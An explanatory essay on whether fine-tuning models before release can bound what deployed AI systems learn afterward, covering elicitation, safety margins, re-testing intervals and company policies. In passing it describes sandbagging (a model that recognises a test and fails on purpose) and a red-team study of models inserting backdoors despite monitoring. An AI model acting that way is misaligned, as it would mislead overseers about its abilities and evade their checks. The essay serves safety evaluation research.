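# Can fine-tuning a model before release bound what it learns after release?

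## How deployed AI models learn, and what an upper bound on ability means

In worst-case fine-tuning, evaluators train an AI model before its release to do as well as it can at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks, and record its score. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. If the score stays low, evaluators have some reason to treat it as a ceiling that the released model should not exceed, whatever people later do with it. This inference is easiest to defend if the model stops changing at release, but many AI products now continue to learn afterward. Some keep notes on past conversations or review old work for recurring mistakes, and a few narrow industrial systems still update the model itself. Whether the ceiling holds for these products depends on how they learn and on what exactly evaluators mean by a ceiling.

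### Weights, training and elicitation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully. A language model's first and longest stage of training is prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely. After a vast number of these shifts, the result is a file of weights, and everything the model can do without outside help depends on it.

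Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, each of which is a question with a good answer or a full record of a task solved step by step. Training adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a grader, such as a program that runs the code or another model, scores them. The algorithm then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning therefore needs only a way to score solutions, not someone to supply them, but the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt scores zero.

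Developers usually apply both before release. For example, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer run of general training, then a supervised stage on examples rewritten by the previous model and filtered by automatic checks, and then reinforcement learning.

A model's test score depends on the prompt and tools it was given, so the score can understate what the model's weights allow it to do. A model that gets a long calculation wrong in plain text may get it right if it can run a short program. Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, whether through prompts, tools, surrounding software or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score the same model reaches with stronger elicitation.

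### Why evaluators look for the most a model can do

A model's average performance is what matters for most purposes, such as answering customers' emails, but it can understate the danger from an attacker, who can pick the best prompt, repeat the attempt and throw away the failures. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts. An attacker who can recognize a success and make fifty independent attempts gets in with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

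A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may mean either that the model is weak or only that the testers did not try very hard. Evaluators push for the highest score they can get to try to rule out the second explanation. According to Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), developers usually test the version they are about to release, along with fine-tuned variants and variants that have not yet had their safety training.

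Those last variants are included because a model's ability is separate from its inclination to use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can potentially do, from propensity, what it tends to do under different conditions, including when it refuses. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations with a legitimate use can apply for Mythos. A test of hacking skill run through Fable's safeguards would partly measure the safeguards.

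The upper bound applies to a model's ability. Worst-case fine-tuning normally removes refusals as well as training skill, so that a low score cannot result from a model declining to try. The bound does not cover whether a system's good behavior could erode during use while its skill stays the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues list this among the ways a learning system can go wrong, and a system could become more dangerous this way without its ability exceeding the bound.

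### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where learning takes place, with three levels of learning above a frozen baseline.

A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. For example, a translation app that handles each sentence on its own is the same system at the thousandth sentence as it was at the first. Its answers to the same sentence may still vary, since language models choose words partly at random, but the probability of each answer does not change.

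The next level is learning within one session. A chatbot's context window is the text it can take into account, which grows to include earlier questions and answers as a conversation continues. A user who mentions that a dinner guest cannot eat nuts should get nut-free recipes for the rest of that chat. If no memory feature is switched on, the chatbot won't have that information in a new chat.

At the third level, the system saves information that persists after the session ends. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, gives the example of a user who once said "I'm vegetarian" and much later asks for help with meal prep. The suggestions should be vegetarian. Software retrieves a stored line of text and adds it to the context window, where it affects the model's answer as any other text would, without any change to the model's weights.

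At the fourth level, experience changes the model's weights. The closest everyday example is the social media feed, whose algorithm adapts to a user's interests in real time, though Transformer calls it only a "kind of" continual learner. A clearer example comes from factories, where Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch data to study models that predict when machines will need maintenance. The data cover 25 product configurations over five years. The models need an update for each new configuration while older configurations are still in production, and there is too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning.

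The paper's notation covers all four cases. A system's output is a random draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the query and z is the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. In a frozen system, z never changes. With learning inside a session, text accumulates in z and is lost when the session ends. A store preserves some of that text, and weight-based learning changes the weights, the part of z that training produced. A system can learn at more than one of these levels. A developer can run the upper two, the store and weight-based learning, separately for each user, so that copies of one product diverge, or centrally, so that whatever the system learns reaches everyone.

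Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out two familiar ways a released model changes, which are one-off fine-tuning by a customer and the developer's release of a new version. Both require a deliberate decision. An upper bound on ability is harder to apply to systems that change during ordinary use, because nobody makes a decision that would prompt new tests.

### Which products learn in late 2026

Learning within a session and memory across sessions are both in wide use. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024, but at first the system saved a note only when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user without waiting for a request. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that a rebuilt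 version followed on June 4, 2026. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which made it affordable to offer them. The process also revises stored notes. For example, after a user's July trip to Singapore, it changes a note that the user is going to say that the user went.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming" for a feature aimed at work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the company announced the feature on May 6, 2026, for Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who build AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the feature, released as a research preview, is a scheduled process that reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the store.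 Developers can let the changes through automatically or review them first. Harvey, which uses the service for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. A customer's figure in a launch announcement is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it suggests that notes can change how much work an agent completes, and not only which personal details a model remembers.

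None of the leading general models updates its weights from use. As Transformer points out, praising an answer in a chat does not change the weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, dated October 27, 2026, still describes language models as "largely static" once deployed. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters. They propose a "sleep" phase meant to do this, but it is research, not a product.

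One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. Another is that a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from hostile ones. Transformer considers frozen weights a good thing for that reason, since developers would have little control over what such a model learned.

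It is safe to say that none of the leading general models learns continually after release as of late 2026, but saying this of all models would be too strong. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents a research design that updates its core memory while it runs. According to Transformer, a small memory module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Among specialized products, the maker of the coding tool Cursor trains its model on data from production use, and MVTec sells factory software with a continual-learning feature, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reports that Mind Lab, a smaller Chinese developer of general models that wants to make training a model as simple as using one, has entered the continual-learning field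 with a model.

### The bound in symbols

Fix one test and one scale, say the percentage of a set of dangerous tasks that a system completes. Let S(test) be the score after the evaluator's worst-case training. Let S(t) be the deployed system's score on the same test at time t after release, with refusals out of the way so that the number reflects ability. Where copies of the system have drifted apart, take the copy that scores highest, since one dangerous copy is enough. The claim is then:

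S(t) ≤ S(test) for every t from 0 to T

T is the horizon, the date until which the evaluator claims the ceiling will hold. The claim also needs to state which tools the system has, which kinds of learning are switched on, and how heavily people use it. Otherwise, the claim would have to hold under all possible conditions.

These invented scores show how the claim can be true at release and false later. The released system completes 31% of the tasks. After worst-case fine-tuning it completes 58%, so S(test) = 58. Experts have judged that real danger begins at 70, which leaves a safety margin of 12 points.

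| Months after release | S(t) | Gain from use, S(t) − S(0) | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 44 | 13 | Yes |
| 6 | 55 | 24 | Yes |
| 9 | 61 | 30 | No |
| 12 | 72 | 41 | No |

An evaluator would have been right to claim that the ceiling would hold for six months, but not for a year. At month nine, the system is 3 points above the ceiling but still below the danger line, because the margin between the two is larger than 3 points. By month twelve, the system is 14 points above the ceiling, which is more than the margin.

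Subtracting S(0) from both sides gives the same claim in a more useful form:

S(t) − S(0) ≤ S(test) − S(0)

The upper bound holds as long as the system gains no more from use than the evaluator's training added, which is 27 points in this example. A frozen system gains nothing from use unless somebody finds better prompts or tools, or retrains the model on purpose, so the only question is whether the evaluator trained the model hard enough to cover those cases. A learning system can improve by itself, so the speed of those gains matters as much as the evaluator's effort.

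The table also makes evaluation look easier than it is, because it gives true scores, which a real test can only estimate. With 100 independent tasks and a true score of 58%, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. A measured score of 61% at month nine could therefore easily be chance, and a real breach of the bound could be mistaken for noise.

On release day, the evaluator has the 31 and the 58 but none of the later numbers. Both came from a snapshot, the fixed version under test, and neither shows how fast the system will learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study the system's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through in use.

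## The case that heavy fine-tuning gives a usable upper bound

The argument for a usable upper bound is that if an evaluator has already trained a model harder on a dangerous task than later use ever will, the result shows roughly the worst the model could become. The evaluator may then not need to know how much the model will learn from use. The best support for this comes from two essays, Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) and Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published. Both discuss when a failed test is good evidence that a model cannot do something. Neither is mainly about systems that keep learning, so the argument depends on extending their reasoning.

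### Why training is better evidence than prompting

A test that relies on prompts can miss an ability because the number of possible prompts is enormous and the result depends on which ones the evaluator thought of, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Hubinger adds a more worrying reason, which is that a model that recognizes a test can give any answer, because nothing in the procedure penalizes a wrong one. In training, the algorithm adjusts the weights toward a better answer after each bad one, whether the model lacked the skill or failed deliberately. If the model still fails after thousands of these adjustments, it probably cannot do the task.

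Hubinger describes two ways to run such a test. In the first, evaluators write multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons, split them at random, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same pool, so the training is about as relevant as it can be without giving away the test answers. The second uses reinforcement learning, for tasks evaluators can score but cannot demonstrate. For example, they could train a model in a sealed environment to rent cloud computers and use them to train other models, then measure how often it succeeds. Since reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, Hubinger suggests first fine-tuning on whatever weak examples people can produce.

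Hubinger was more confident in the version with ready-made examples, and expected evaluators to be able to trust it "until we are well into the superhuman capability regime". This expectation assumes that the model performs as well as it can during training, and Hubinger made an exception for models that can write to their own database or edit their own weights.

The biology test measures both what the model knew at the start and whether it can learn the necessary knowledge through training. A score after fine-tuning therefore already includes some learning, so evaluators might be able to infer something from it about a system that will keep learning.

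The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated a similar idea more precisely in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023). ("Sandbagging" means performing below one's ability.) The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has, then existing training methods can get the model to do it. If this is right, a model that still fails at a checkable task after serious training probably cannot do it. In Carlsmith's example, the task is to hack a computer that would show a blue banana on its screen only if someone had hacked it. Evaluators who could not hack the computer themselves could still see the banana and reward the model. A weaker version covers only tasks that people can already do, for which they can also supply demonstrations.

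Carlsmith was "pretty unsure" whether the hypothesis is true. One difficulty is what "can" means. If it means that a little training would bring the ability out, the hypothesis is true by definition. For a learning system, "can" would also have to include tasks that the system manages only after months of use, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

Experiments in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) give some support to the preference for training over prompting. Fine-tuning attacks often matched or outperformed prompt-based attacks, so they gave a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar prompts could unlock.

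### What the score is meant to bound

Clymer defines a capability evaluation by its result, a number that particular models will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Producing that number takes four steps, which Clymer illustrates with a study of backdoors, hidden flaws in software that let an attacker in later:

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a developer's code over the course of a deployment.
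2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The researchers wrote programming problems in which a model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, prompted the model to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the original measure. The researchers used statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of the number of backdoors in real use.

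Worst-case fine-tuning is a method of elicitation, so even a perfect training run can give a misleading upper bound if the proxy task is poor or the extrapolation is wrong.

Elicitation can bound two things. Human-bounding elicitation, as Clymer calls it, estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or fine-tuning it. This covers, for example, a criminal who fine-tunes a stolen model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model could become because inputs in real use "unlock" behavior that did not appear in testing, as when a coding agent starts to insert backdoors only after it encounters a certain company's code. Learning after deployment can involve both, since a system can get useful lessons from a hostile user on purpose or from ordinary work by accident.

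For either purpose, the evaluator replaces an unknown person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a "bounding adversary". For people, the evaluator compares labor and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled on average. If the team cannot get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably cannot either. The whole community of open-source developers would be more capable than the team, but the team can read the methods that community publishes, just as the terrorist can, so it should stay competitive with the terrorist.

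Clymer applies this reasoning only to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed, and suggests forecasting and periodic re-testing for other deployments. A developer probably cannot build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods keep improving. A system that learns from use is not stationary either, so this reasoning does not cover it.

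### From a fixed model to one that keeps learning

The argument can still apply to systems that learn after release if the evaluator's training run stands in for deployment. A learning system changes during use because it gets examples, practice and feedback. The evaluator can deliberately supply all of these before release, in a more concentrated form. If the evaluator trains the model better than deployment will, the model cannot learn more in deployment than it did in the evaluator's training run.

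In symbols, let F(e, d) be the best score the released model reaches with an amount of training e on examples d. The evaluator's result is S(test) = F(e_test, d_test). If learning from use works like training, the deployed system's score at time t is S(t) = F(e_t, d_t), where e_t and d_t are the practice and the examples that use has supplied so far. Then, if e_t is no larger than e_test and d_t is no more instructive than d_test:

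S(t) = F(e_t, d_t) ≤ F(e_test, d_test) = S(test)

Too much training can make a model worse, which would seem to invalidate the upper bound. Evaluators can address this by saving versions during training and reporting the best one. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version they have (METR, 2024).

"Instructive" is harder to define. If it just means "leads to a higher score", the inequality is true by definition and evaluators learn nothing from it. They need a definition they can apply before release, based for example on how closely the examples match the dangerous task and whether the answers are correct.

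In the invented example, the system had passed its 58% ceiling by month nine. A supporter of the ceiling would reply that the evaluator stopped training too early. After a thorough run, the ceiling would fail only if ordinary use, most of which has nothing to do with hacking, taught the system more hacking than a training program designed to teach it.

That reply is only as good as four premises, listed here with an invented way in which each could fail:

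| Premise | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| EFFORT | The evaluator trains the model at least as much, and at least as well, as use will | A million users give the system more practice than a month in the laboratory |
| DATA | The evaluator's examples are at least as instructive as those the system meets in use | A customer's private records contain a technique that the evaluator's examples lack |
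| TARGET | The evaluator trains and tests the model on the tasks that will matter | The evaluator tests attacks on office networks, but the danger comes from attacks on power stations |
| CHANNEL | Changing the weights can produce any ability that memory would produce | A year of accumulated notes gives the system a skill that no practical training run reproduces |

EFFORT and DATA are the two conditions in the inequality. TARGET matters because F is a score on one particular test. CHANNEL concerns the assumption that learning from use works like training, which is not obviously true of a system that only takes notes.

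### What evaluators have that users lack

EFFORT and DATA are plausible because evaluators have real advantages over the people who will use the system.

Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" model, which has not had safety training, with the filters on prompts and answers switched off. METR treats refusals as "spurious" failures, which have little to do with underlying ability and which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. Under its guidelines, evaluators can fix such a failure and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. They try to train away "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, on practice tasks, but any that remain on the final test count against the model.

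The recorded ceiling can therefore be higher than any score the model reached. If a model completes 52 of 100 tasks and fails six more only because it refused or its software crashed, the evaluator can record 58. METR wants the score to represent what "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible, without the evaluator having to do all that enhancement. It offered its guidelines as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

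Evaluators can also have answer keys, which let them grade thousands of attempts at once for reinforcement learning. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may wait weeks to find out whether a step worked, and a system learning from their results would have to wait too.

Experts can write demonstrations, and they can judge answers that an automatic grader cannot. Clymer notes that a person can take a week to construct or evaluate an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes. This extra time should keep human-made training material useful until models are far better than people at the task.

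Finally, a developer has large amounts of computing power and can devote a whole training run to one dangerous skill, whereas a released system's learning is spread across everything its customers want from it.

Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data gives "a more reliable upper-bound", but outside evaluators often can only send prompts and read answers. The outside evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had at most a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong, so a low score from such a short evaluation is weak support for EFFORT.

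Developers do not have this access problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests meant "to measure the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment, and in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) the company fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. One reader who worked on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The fine-tuned variants that developers usually test may not have been trained as hard as possible on a dangerous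 task.

Critics set a high bar for evaluators' effort. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), misuse tests work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. If the weights are public or leaked, attackers have almost the same means as evaluators. Carlsmith sets a slightly lower bar and considers a misuse test accurate if evaluators can draw out the dangerous behavior about as well as the people they are worried about. On either standard, the case for a usable upper bound is stronger when the weights stay on the developer's servers, because users then cannot train the model however they choose.

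More money may not fix one weakness of DATA. A model that imitates expert demonstrations can score below what it would reach by its own methods, because the best way for a model to do a task may not be the human way. Clymer reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that suit the model, but only if the search is wide enough. Demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough to train the model properly.

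Pacchiardi and colleagues propose mapping what a system could become, and they accept that fine-tuning before release has much the same aim. But they object that current tests ignore specific information about how people will use the system. This objection counts most against the premise DATA.

### The right tasks, and learning through memory

For TARGET, evaluators only have to cover the abilities that could cause severe harm, since foreseeing everything a system might learn would be hopeless. OpenAI, for example, tracks three areas: biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also helps to test a proxy that is an easier but necessary part of the dangerous task, because a model that cannot learn that part cannot do the whole task. This reasoning fails if the model can cause the same harm without that part.

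Hubinger's random split doesn't protect against a badly chosen pool of questions, because it only measures how well the model learns tasks like those in the pool. METR lists as a warning sign a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test. The training may have fitted the model to the practice tasks instead of improving the skill in general.

CHANNEL matters most for today's leading products because they learn by storing notes, not by changing weights. The argument for it is that a note has no effect until the model reads it, and the weights determine what the model does with what it reads. Fine-tuning on the same information should therefore be able to produce the same behavior without the note. Where it can't, the evaluator can give the fine-tuned model notes too.

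Clymer doubts that training can always bring out a model's ability to learn after release. A model trained to learn over a few days of work might turn out to be able to keep learning for a month. If developers can't train it directly on month-long learning, fine-tuning may not bring out that ability. Hubinger's exception for models with a writable database also covers many systems with memory, although Hubinger makes it because such models might resist training more easily.

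CHANNEL has to cover cases like Harvey's reported gain from Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, which left the model's weights unchanged. For CHANNEL to hold there, fine-tuning the same model on legal drafting would have to improve it at least as much, and Harvey's figure doesn't include that comparison.

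## The case that the bound holds for a limited time and needs a margin

A bound can be useful even if it doesn't last. If evaluators can show that a system will stay below a dangerous level of capability for the next four months, the developer can release it now and test it again in three months. This is a middle position between trusting one heavy round of fine-tuning and rejecting such tests for learning systems altogether. It requires an estimate of how fast the system improves and a developer who can still withdraw it.

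### A series of fixed deployments

No red team can anticipate all future research, so in the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer proposes dividing a changing deployment into intervals and treating the system as fixed within each one. Evaluators would test the system under current conditions and retest it as those conditions change, for instance when someone publishes a better way to fine-tune models.

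Clymer was mainly concerned with outside progress, such as new training methods that people apply to an old model. A system that learns from use also changes through that use, but the same procedure can cover this with one adjustment. Clymer wants the fixed deployment to be a conservative approximation of the real one, so evaluators should test a learning system as it might be at the end of the interval. If an agent builds up notes, for example, evaluators could fill its memory with the most useful notes they can write or collect, and then carry out the worst-case fine-tuning with those notes in place.

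Re-testing only helps if the developer can act on a bad result. Clymer therefore requires that the software remain secure on the developer's servers. Once outsiders have the weights, through open release or theft, the developer can't see what their copies have learned or switch them off. The bound would then have to hold for as long as anyone kept a copy, against every method published in that time, and nobody knows how to calculate a margin for that.

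Controlling the weights may not be enough for systems that learn through memory. Their notes are text, so a customer who has collected a year of useful notes can give them to a different model after the developer withdraws the first. Separate memory for each customer also makes the test harder, because finding the highest-scoring copy could mean reading private data.

### How long a margin lasts

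Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and one model completes 45% after worst-case fine-tuning. The safety margin is 15 percentage points. If the score rises by 2.5 points a month, it reaches 60% in six months (15 / 2.5), so evaluators have to finish the next test by then.

With a danger threshold D, a tested score S, an allowance for error e and a monthly growth rate r, the time available is:

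T = (D − S − e) / r

The calculation starts from the fine-tuned score of 45, even though the released system would score lower without fine-tuning. This is deliberately cautious, because someone might fine-tune a copy to reach 45 on the first day.

Anyone who trusts a single heavy test would object that r should be close to zero, because fine-tuning has already taught the model whatever it could learn from use. Evaluators can check this by repeating the original training on the system after several months of use and seeing whether the score has gone up. Any gain beyond chance comes from use if they repeat the old method, but it also includes progress in elicitation if they switch to the newest one. The gain with the newest method belongs in the formula, while the gain with the old method shows whether the model learned anything from use that fine-tuning hadn't already taught it.

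If the score rises by 5 points a month instead of 2.5, the same margin lasts only three months. The score of 45 is also an estimate, and on 100 tasks its standard error is again about 5 points. A cautious evaluator might allow for two standard errors and assume the true score could be 55, which would also shorten the interval considerably.

| Tested score | Allowance for error | Growth per month | Months until the score could reach 60 |
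|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 45 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 45 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 45 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Lengthening the test to 400 tasks would halve the standard error and make the interval in the last row two months. But extra tasks would not correct a score that is too low because the fine-tuning was poor. Clymer accepts that elicitation may miss some of a model's ability, provided that a safety margin covers the shortfall, so someone has to estimate the size of that shortfall.

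The growth rate is harder to estimate than the error. A new system has no earlier test to calculate it from, so evaluators have to use the rate of a similar system or start with short intervals and lengthen them if little changes. The rate can also jump partway through an interval. If growth in the example doubles two months after the test, the score reaches 60 at month four, and a re-test planned for month five comes too late.

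Sudden changes of this size happen across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. An evaluator who used the previous two years of data to set an interval in March 2024 would have made it almost twice as long as it should have been.

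### What company policies and the EU code require

Anthropic once had a rule much like this calculation. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" or every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency, so tripling both computing power and efficiency increases it ninefold. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous. With a test at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

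In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six months of accumulated improvements and dropped the sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explains both changes in its log of updates to the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the delay had allowed better elicitation, so the company chose a longer interval to avoid rushed work. It dropped the buffer because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further research would affect scores and a requirement that elicitation match the effort of likely attackers.

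Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, no longer counts accumulated improvements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has released to the public. It must also do an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The reports must include capability evaluations, but the policy doesn't require those evaluations to include fine-tuning and sets no numerical margin.

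The policy also has no specific provision for a released system that learns between reports. The extra analysis for public models applies when a model is released, so a system that became more capable while in use would not clearly trigger it. The rule for internal models would apply, because it depends on what the company finds, regardless of how the model gained its capabilities. For public systems, the regular report is the main safeguard. A report may describe models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a gain in capability just after that date could go about seven months without a public analysis.

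The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use, because elicitation methods keep improving. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release the weights. Under the framework, a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model can also require a new assessment. Launching a memory feature might count as such a change, but it is less clear that the gradual growth of the memory afterward would.

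In the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, a schedule similar to Anthropic's. The February 2025 version instead used "alert thresholds", set low enough to give a warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. This reverses the interval calculation, because the company chooses the interval first and then finds a margin to suit it.

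The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fits learning systems best. Companies that sign it agree to keep a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for improvements in a model after its assessment. Those improvements would include gains from use, whether they come from new weights or from notes. The code lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique. It also requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to run lighter tests at chosen points between full assessments. But it lets each company choose the size of the margin, which is the most important number in the interval calculation.

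### Whether the old intervals are still short enough

Anthropic moved to six months in October 2024, when its models were improving more slowly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to measure how much the pace has changed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

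At that rate, six months now bring as much improvement as about eleven months did before. To keep the same amount of progress between tests, Anthropic would have to shorten a six-month interval to about 3.2 months (2.1 to 4 months across the confidence interval). On the central estimate, the short end of its current three-to-six-month range is about right, but the long end is too long.

This estimate can't be used directly as r in the formula, because it compares successive models rather than one system before and after use. It is still indirectly relevant, because the methods that improve new models may also help someone fine-tune an old one, and each new model may be better at learning from its notes. The estimate is also uncertain, since METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

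Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise steady pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had not released are included. An outside evaluator who relied on public scores could therefore have chosen too long an interval.

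The tests may also understate growth. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means models score close to the maximum and have little room to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If a test records only half the real growth, the formula gives an interval twice as long as it should be.

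Regular reports can also leave disagreement about whether a model has crossed a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that this had already happened. On November 10, nearly four months after July 15, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

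### When updates come faster than tests

The time it takes to run a good test limits how short the interval can be. If testing takes L months, evaluators must start no later than T − L. In the last row of the table, T is one month. The 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations also take about a month, so evaluators would have to start the next test as soon as they finished the last one. Anthropic found even three months too tight for careful work. Yet the maker of Cursor can put new weights into service about every five hours, or more than 130 times during a test that lasts 20 business days.

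However, developers choose when to release updates. A company can let a private copy of the model learn for a month, test the result and release it only if it passes. Lighter tests, or monitors that forecast behavior, could help the company decide which updates need a full test. This solves the problem for changes to the weights, because users get a series of frozen models, each with its own ceiling. But users no longer see the product learn continuously.

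Holding back notes is less practical. Someone who tells a chatbot about a nut allergy doesn't want to wait a month for it to remember. A developer could let personal details through immediately and hold back only lessons that make an agent better at its work, especially lessons shared among all users. Developers can already review the changes that Anthropic's "dreaming" makes, but a person reading a list of notes could easily miss what a capable model could do with all of them together, so review can't replace testing the model with the notes installed.

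Competition also gives developers a reason not to wait. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In version 3.4 of the policy, it promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

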